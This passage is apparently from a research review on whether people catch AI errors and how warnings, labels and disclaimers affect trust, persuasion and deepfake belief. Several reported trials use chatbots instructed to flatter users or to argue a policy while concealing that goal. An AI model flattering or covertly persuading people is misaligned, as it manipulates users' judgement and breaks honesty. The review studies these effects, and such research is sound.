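People who checked more non-AI websites were no more likely to answer correctly. After adjusting for other factors, people's odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people stuck to the answer they saw first and were satisfied once a single source agreed with it.

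This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered with a mosquito, and many people have heard that mosquitoes kill the most humans. A web search would probably help more with ordinary facts. People who agree to install a tracking extension may also differ from other users.

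General doubt about the chatbot did not make people more accurate overall. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate as a result. Those who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

Familiarity with AI terms such as "token" and "retrieval-augmented generation" helped people answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, although those who knew the terms checked no more often than others. The average participant rated their knowledge of these terms at 2.7 out of 5. Most AI builders would be near the top of that scale, so they may catch errors that their users miss, even when both can use the same search button.

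A friendly tone may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis agreed with its wrong answers more often than other participants did. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect appeared only for wrong answers. But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so friendliness may make people agree more with any answer.

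### Explanations, sources and contradictions

After the think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment to see which features of an answer help people reject it when it is wrong. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, along with answers from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. People responded to them as follows:

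| What came with the answer | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The middle column is a hit rate for errors and the last column is a false alarm rate. When people saw only the answer, they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Users would probably catch more errors on easier questions, so these percentages may not be typical.

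Explanations made people less curious and more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When a wrong answer had no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it had an explanation. Developers who add explanations to help users check the reasoning may therefore lead them to check less. Older research on simpler AI systems often found the same effect, so better-written explanations don't seem to have removed it.

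Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 10 percentage points and lowered it for right answers by 6 points, although the second difference could be due to chance. People also spent about half a minute longer on a wrong answer when it came with sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on one in all four tasks that offered them. When participants clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were already suspicious of the answer.

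The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor sources could do harm, because some participants said an answer seemed more credible just for having links.

People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, but still only 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

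About 70% of the time, people accepted an answer that contained evidence against itself. Like the missing shadow in the picture experiment, such a contradiction is obvious only to those who know about it, so developers may overestimate how many users will notice it. However, the comparison rests on only three questions, and the contradictions were accidental.

### Answers that admit uncertainty

Developers can also have a model admit when it is unsure. In their experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw no such phrases, and a fourth had no AI. The AI was wrong on half of the questions. The table gives the estimated share of questions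 that people answered correctly:

| Group and type of answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, unsure answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, unsure answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| AI group that saw no uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

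First-person uncertain wording raised people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. Impersonal uncertain wording raised it by about 15 and lowered it by 12. People who saw uncertain wording were still less accurate on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Over all the questions, people in the first-person group were right 72.8% of the time, significantly more than the 63.9% in the AI group that saw no uncertainty. The impersonal group's 67.9% did not differ significantly from either. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the AI group that saw no uncertainty. A company worried about losing customers may therefore leave out the first-person wording.

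The researchers added the uncertain phrases at random, so an answer that began with one was no more likely to be wrong. Wording that reflects the model's confidence should work better. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed.

However, a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Farquhar and colleagues, introduced a way to estimate that confidence without outside sources. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that this method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5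 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.79, the wrong answer gets the higher score in about one in five pairs.

Because of this, a model that withholds answers whenever it is unsure would also withhold many correct ones. In the same paper's scenario, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Out of 100 answers, the system would withhold at least 38 right ones to remove about 23 wrong ones. Marking those answers as uncertain would keep them available, but users would then see a warning on more right answers than wrong ones and might learn to ignore it.

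### Telling users where a system fails

A more specific approach is to tell users what kinds of mistake a system tends to make. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried this in three kinds of task, and that people became better at detecting errors and at deciding when to rely on the AI. Blanchard and colleagues consider such descriptions more promising than a general notice that AI can make mistakes, but point out that the evidence is limited.

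With this approach, a team that has seen its assistant invent citations can tell users to check citations, instead of assuming that they will notice the false ones. But the team has to find the pattern first and update the description whenever the model changes. Users may also become less careful about types of error the description leaves out.

Information about a system's weaknesses can also lead people to reject good advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of the 42 participants who saw the AI display an average confidence of 80%, only 11 (26%) noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback on every practice task, and 31 of 42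 (74%) recognised it. These participants followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their overall results did not significantly improve.

People can also learn about failures by watching them happen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Those who saw one failure bid $0.27 on average, and those who saw five bid $0.21.

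If participants had expected the same success rates, the chance would have been worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. Their bids fell by 6 cents, while the expected value fell by 20 cents, and people who had seen the tool work nine times out of ten bid much less than $0.45. Some may have bid less because they doubted their own ability to write the tool's instructions.

Failures on simple diagrams put people off only slightly more than failures on complex ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a larger difference. A very basic mistake made users little more careful than a mistake on a hard task did in this experiment, though a developer might expect one such mistake to be enough to make them careful.

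### Making users think first

Some designs require people to think before they can accept an answer. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, such designs reduced overreliance among people making decisions about nutrition, but often frustrated them.

Later work with language models is less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which 400 people solved logic problems from the law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. In one version, the AI's advice implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. Another version highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and a third displayed a disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after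 making a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't fully protect them from an overconfident AI. Everyone in the experiments by Li and colleagues answered first, but people with the overconfident AI still adopted its advice more often than people whose AI displayed accurate confidence (70% compared with 57%). The overconfident AI raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the AI with accurate confidence. The experiments had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so committing to an answer may still have helped.

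### As models improve

The newest language model named in any of these experiments is GPT-4.1, and current models are considerably stronger. They make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to catch, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. When designing their experiment, Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from a public collection that earlier models had answered wrongly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They kept one and wrote the other five themselves, looking for topics on which reliable sources disagree or a small detail changes the answer. Users would also find errors on such topics hard to check.

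A more accurate model also changes which features look best. Suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and that people reject right and wrong answers at the same rates as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with explanations and sources:

| What comes with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (out of 100) | Right answers rejected (out of 900) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
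| Nothing | 22 | 295 | 627 |
| Explanation | 17 | 196 | 721 |
| Sources | 32 | 239 | 693 |
| Explanation and sources | 23 | 181 | 742 |

Explanations alone now produce more correct decisions than sources alone, because so many of the answers are right. When half the answers were wrong, sources alone produced more, and the two would be equal if about 75% of answers were right. A team that measured only total correct decisions would choose explanations, and would let through 15 more errors per 1,000 answers than with sources. That might be acceptable for film titles but not for drug doses. Offering both would be better than explanations alone on every measure, although users would need more time.

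People would probably behave somewhat differently with a more accurate assistant. They would have less reason to reject its right answers, but they might also stop questioning its wrong ones. If so, the share of errors that users notice would fall as the model improved.

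## Randomised trials of warnings and AI labels

Adding a notice is much cheaper than changing how a product answers. Researchers have tested many notices in randomised trials, in which chance decides who sees the notice, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the notice itself. The results look contradictory at first, partly because notices carry four different messages, and each relies on users to do something different next:

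| Message | What users should do next | When that can work |
|---|---|---|
| This is AI | Apply whatever caution they think AI deserves | They did not already know |
| This may be wrong | Check the answer | They can tell which answers need checking and have a way to do it |
| This system tends to fail in this way | Watch for that kind of failure | They can see the failure when it happens to them |
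| This system is trying to persuade you | Discount its arguments | They can hold back without having to find a mistake |

A footer such as "AI-generated, may be inaccurate" combines the first two messages, so a trial of it could not show which one caused any effect.

### Notices that an answer may be wrong

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" in a trial of 186 medical students and found no detectable effect. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, in favour of the diagnosis they had rejected. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

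The trial is a weaker test than its title suggests. Students who saw no notice rejected about 85% of the advice, so there was little reliance left to reduce. The researchers had also written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who changed an answer hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of changes. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the notice may have made a few students think harder.

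A general notice did better in one part of the experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway towards it.

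| Task | Notice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | No | 66% | 56% |
| Logic questions | Yes | 71% | 44% |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% |
| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% |

On the logic questions, people with the notice relied less on bad advice without relying less on good advice. On the jars, they relied somewhat less on both, but neither change was statistically significant. The logic result is encouraging but uncertain. Bo and colleagues compared three designs with ordinary advice on four measures of how well people told good advice from bad, one for the logic questions and three for the jars. Only one of those 12 comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance.

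If the effect is real, it probably came from participants thinking about the advice rather than checking it elsewhere, because the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources. The notice was part of the advice, so it was closer to the in-conversation tips Simon Willison proposed than to a footer. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

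A general warning may still be useful as preparation for a specific correction. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people read a misleading text written by AI. Telling them that generative AI makes errors did not by itself reduce the text's influence, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. A company that discovers a wrong answer after sending it could therefore benefit from having warned users earlier, provided it also tells them about the mistake.

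### Warning people about flattery

A notice can name a particular failing instead of mentioning mistakes in general. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of notice with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

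One group saw no label. A second saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence on how this harms relationships and well-being. The table gives each label's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

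| Measured after the conversation | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

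Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but had no statistically significant effect on how right they thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the system without reducing its influence.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The warnings' effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are only slightly smaller than the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), which did reach statistical significance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the margins of error for this belief extend to about 0.2. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect that the trial could not confirm. The evidence on making amends is clearer, because the results for the longer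 warning rule out an improvement of 0.15.

Even so, people responded surprisingly little to a sentence describing exactly what the chatbot was doing to them. One possible reason is that neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for. If flattery works through those feelings, doubting the chatbot's objectivity may not help much. Another is the third-person effect. Readers may accept that chatbots flatter other people but believe that this one has understood their own case correctly.

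### Disclosing an attempt to persuade

Labels that only identify a chatbot as AI also do not make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026) reports a trial in which 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide this goal. One group saw no label, and another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

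Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But it gave them little new information, since 98–99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

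The card that quoted the instructions cut the increase by about half, to 6.3 points. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw this card thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it, so campaigns have a good reason not to disclose the instructions voluntarily.

PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment with a similar result for written messages. In it, 92% of participants believed the label saying who wrote the message, but it did not change how persuasive the message was.

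Orchinik and Rand reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026) that a short general warning can also reduce persuasion. Their two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against each participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle. Some participants first read a warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate".

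The warning reduced the change in people's views by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also read which side the chatbot would take, and their views changed by 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning. Combining all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

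### Why these warnings reduced persuasion

Orchinik and Rand call their warning "AI literacy", but its wording is closer to the intent disclosure than to a notice about mistakes, because it gives readers a reason to think the chatbot may be trying to get something from them. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial gave no such reason, which probably explains most of the difference between the two trials' results. But Orchinik and Rand's warning also mentions errors and one-sided information, and neither trial tested the parts of its message separately.

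People can also act on a warning about persuasion without knowing anything about the subject, by giving the arguments less weight, whereas a medical student warned about errors has to work out which diagnosis is right. This fits a study by Puppart and Aru, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

The warning about persuasion worked but the warning about flattery apparently didn't, which is harder to explain. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually disagreed with people, so they may have welcomed a reason to dismiss it. The flattering chatbot agreed with users, so heeding the warning meant giving up a conclusion they liked.

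Orchinik and Rand's warnings, which cut persuasion in half, and Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warnings, which had no reliable effect, may also have had effects of similar size. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, 6.8 points equalled 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 27 points. If views varied about as much among Orchinik and Rand's participants, their warnings had effects of roughly 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations, about the same as the flattery warnings' estimated effect on people's belief that they were right. Orchinik and Rand measured views before and after the conversation, which makes a small effect easier to detect, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured that belief only afterwards.

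Neither persuasion trial measured whether people became better at recognising false claims. Someone who discounts everything a persuasive chatbot says will also discount what is true. If a public health agency used a chatbot to correct a medical myth, an honest disclosure might halve the benefit, although Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested that kind of persuasion.

An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot. A general warning avoids this problem, because a school or browser could show it without knowing the chatbot's instructions. In the second experiment, the general warning did about as well as the more specific one, though a trial of that size could have missed a modest difference.

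### Labels on images and news articles

People reading a news feed often don't know that content came from AI, so a label gives them more new information than it would in a chat. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

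In the first of two experiments, labelling the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for labelling it as manipulated and 0.23 for labelling it as false. In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The AI-generated label did much less to reduce sharing of the posts. It lowered stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced willingness to share. People may share an image they know is fake because it is funny, so sharing isn't always a failure to recognise it. But a platform that wants to slow the spread of a false story needs a label that says the story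 is misleading.

These effects may be smaller on a real platform. Participants saw a single post and reported what they would do, and even then some said they had missed the label at first. But the experiments took place in late 2023, when the labels were unfamiliar, and people may understand them better now.

Labels also lower belief in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true or written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on an article about universal basic income with 3,861 British adults. Their sample is better than most in this kind of research because the survey company recruited people from randomly chosen addresses rather than relying on volunteers.

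A line saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and readers' interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. The line had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. As in the chatbot trials, people thought less of the source but kept their opinion on the issue.

Familiarity with AI appeared to reduce the label's effect. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Based on the published figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points for this half and about 0.24 points for the rest. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may have shrunk since.

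If a platform labels only some AI images, users may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. Wittenberg and colleagues call this possibility "implied authenticity" but did not test it, and they note that some earlier evidence suggests the opposite.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels half of them. Of the 900 unlabelled images, 100 (11%) are AI-generated, compared with 20% of the whole feed. Users would be right to trust an unlabelled image a little more, but should not treat it as verified. The unlabelled AI images would probably also be more deceptive than average, since people who set out to deceive have the most reason to avoid the label.

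### Knowing that a video is fake

A warning attached to one particular item gives people much more information than a general notice, but it still doesn't fully remove the item's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe, or a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some videos were real recordings of actors and others were deepfakes, meaning that AI had produced or altered them. A general warning mentioned that deepfakes exist, while a specific one said that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

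| Video | Warning | Bribery | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake | Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | General | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | None | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence, but about half of the people who saw the warning still treated the confession as evidence, many of them even though they believed the warning. In an earlier experiment with the bribery video, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still gave its content as a reason for finding the official guilty.

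Some of these participants may have been thinking about the story rather than the evidence. The official doesn't exist, so a participant could reasonably take the confession as the researchers' way of saying what happened in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. The experiments in the table also had small groups, with 34 to 60 people in each.

Spearing and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 1,250 people read several statements about a hit-and-run accident, again fictional, and then decided who was responsible. Some also saw a deepfake video in which a witness accused a local politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered judgements of the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations, calculated from the published test result. This effect was far larger than that of any AI label in the other trials, but people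 who saw the video with the warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw it.

The general warning in the bribery experiment made people more doubtful without making them better at telling the deepfake from the real recording. Those who read it were no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, but they were less willing to find the official guilty, whichever recording they saw. Lewis and colleagues found something similar in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. When they asked people to pick out the deepfake from five videos, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, only 21.6% chose correctly, according to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*.

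In Clark and Lewandowsky's second bribery experiment, 28 of the 34 people who got the specific warning thought that the deepfake was fake. When explaining their judgement, 20 of those 28 pointed to something in the video itself, such as visual flaws, and only 12 mentioned the warning. Yet people who saw the same video without a warning gave answers that were on average close to "impossible to say". Once people had read that the video was fake, its flaws apparently seemed like good evidence. A developer who knows that an image came from a model may likewise see flaws in it and expect users to see them too.

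### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws and policies require chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are not human, to try to prevent emotional dependence. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may not help people who deliberately seek out a chatbot for company, and could harm those who are already isolated. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

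They first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them that it isn't human could therefore encourage them to reveal more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, adds that what people tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

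Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could cause distress. Telling lonely people that their one source of support isn't a person may make them feel lonelier. They warn that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

One reason for reminders is that people readily attribute a mind to anything that talks fluently. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests that a single notice at the start may therefore not prevent attachment, and that disclosure may need to be continuous, adapted to the situation and combined with limits on how the chatbot behaves. Reminders are also useful where people could mistake a chatbot for a human, as in customer service or an online support group. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo agree that reminders can be useful in some settings.

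The two sides disagree most about emotional conversations. The review says companion chatbots may need reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider reminders riskiest for people who come to the chatbot out of loneliness. Both the benefit and the danger are plausible guesses that trials so far have not settled. Ibrahim and colleagues' "not human" banner stayed on the screen throughout a personal conversation and did not make people less likely to return or less inclined to feel understood. That supports the claim that reminders do little, but it was one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the published results do not cover loneliness or distress. A useful trial would follow regular users of companion chatbots for weeks, vary the timing and wording of reminders, and watch closely for harm.

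### What a label can fix

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, at most 2% of people without a label didn't know they were talking to AI, so almost nobody could learn this from the label. A label is more useful to people who might otherwise mistake a fake photograph for a real one, or a chatbot for a human, like the unwarned participants in Kober and colleagues' experiment.

A label can't give people the ability to check an answer, and it doesn't make them willing to. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes appears under right and wrong answers alike, so readers still don't know whether a particular answer is wrong. Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants never checked, even with a search button on the page.

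Developers can easily mistake users' memory of a label for evidence that it protects them. Of the people shown Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label, 97.8% said they remembered it, so a team that measured only recall might have concluded that the label worked. But 29.5% of people who had seen no label also said they remembered one, so even a test of recall needs a comparison group. To find out whether the label protects anybody, the team would have to show it to some users and not others, and compare what they go on to believe or do.

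## Surveys and observations of products in use

Surveys and observations show what people believe and do outside the laboratory. Researchers running them seldom know whether a particular answer was wrong, whereas in experiments they decide which answers are wrong and which items come from AI. Surveys and observations are therefore better evidence about awareness and habits than about recognition.

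### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public service advertising, surveyed 1,503 US adults. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. An open-ended question asked whether people check its output and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

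People can know that AI makes mistakes without recognising the one in front of them. Someone who knew that 4% of an assistant's answers were wrong still wouldn't know which ones to doubt. Many respondents said they check "just in case", which doesn't depend on noticing anything wrong. But 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check for these reasons may not do so when the only errors are hard to spot.

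People who used generative AI were no more likely than non-users to say that it often makes mistakes. If users noticed most of the errors they met, we might expect them to be more aware of errors than non-users. But people who run into many errors may stop using AI, which would hide the difference.

People probably check less than the 75% figure suggests. Checking sounds responsible, and the question came after others about AI's mistakes, which may have reminded people that they should check. Some respondents also counted reading an answer for tone or grammar as checking. Only 25% described comparing the output with another source, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

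"At least sometimes" can also mean rarely. If 75% of users each checked one answer in five, they would check only 15% of all answers.

Recorded behaviour suggests that most people do check occasionally. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 68% of participants visited a non-AI website for at least one question. That is close to the survey's 75%, although these participants knew they were in a study. Checking more websites didn't make them more accurate, so a developer who took the survey's 75% as the share of errors users catch would greatly overestimate users' ability to spot errors.

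The people who didn't check gave reasons that a stronger reminder might not overcome. Some used AI only for entertainment or other things they considered unimportant. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some trusted the answers, in one case because AI "has access to the entire internet". Several had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable. If they missed errors while they were still checking, those missed errors would have added to their trust.

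### When users find out about an error

Finding an error doesn't necessarily make people more careful. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Among the many who felt that AI had made them more capable, even errors with serious consequences did not significantly change how they used it.

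One participant, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. The student laughed the mistake off, saying that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable". The student had plenty of general scepticism and good technical knowledge by the standards of the group, but still missed the error at first. A German lawyer in the study said that chatbots present wrong results so believably that it is difficult to tell whether a result is correct.

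The researchers chose people who had already made AI part of their daily lives, so the study would have missed anyone who gave up on it after a bad mistake. The study also relies largely on what participants remembered and chose to report. But it shows that developers can't safely assume one bad experience with AI will teach users to check its output.

### The case against repeating a warning

Kelley and colleagues argue against showing users a vague warning every time they use a product. Most of their respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes. When they marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful, they preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" to reminders that AI can be wrong. Some wanted to know how to check quickly, and others asked how often AI is wrong and which topics it handles best. Kelley and colleagues still think that products should state clearly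 that AI can make mistakes, and that new users may need to hear it more often.

Advice on how to check output is more useful than a general caution if users are willing to follow it. But the exercise measured which phrases people liked, and people may dislike a warning that protects them. Respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving", which doesn't help them find mistakes and might make them less careful.

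Three of the five authors work at Google, which sells generative AI and would benefit from fewer off-putting warnings. The recommendation to tell users about improvements to the models also suits the company. The advice should therefore be tested in independent trials, but the conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss the survey, whose less flattering results the paper also reports. The paper also provides a little evidence about developers themselves, because its authors warn against placing too much of the burden of accuracy on users and call for better checking tools. These Google employees, at least, don't assume that awareness is enough.

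### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Some warnings appear in the answer itself, such as a chatbot's statement that it is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models include one. They collected 500 medical questions based on what people search for online and put each of them three times to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice:

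| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did decline on this measure, but the averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, which already left out the disclaimer nearly three quarters of the time. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other models released that year almost never included one. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never did.

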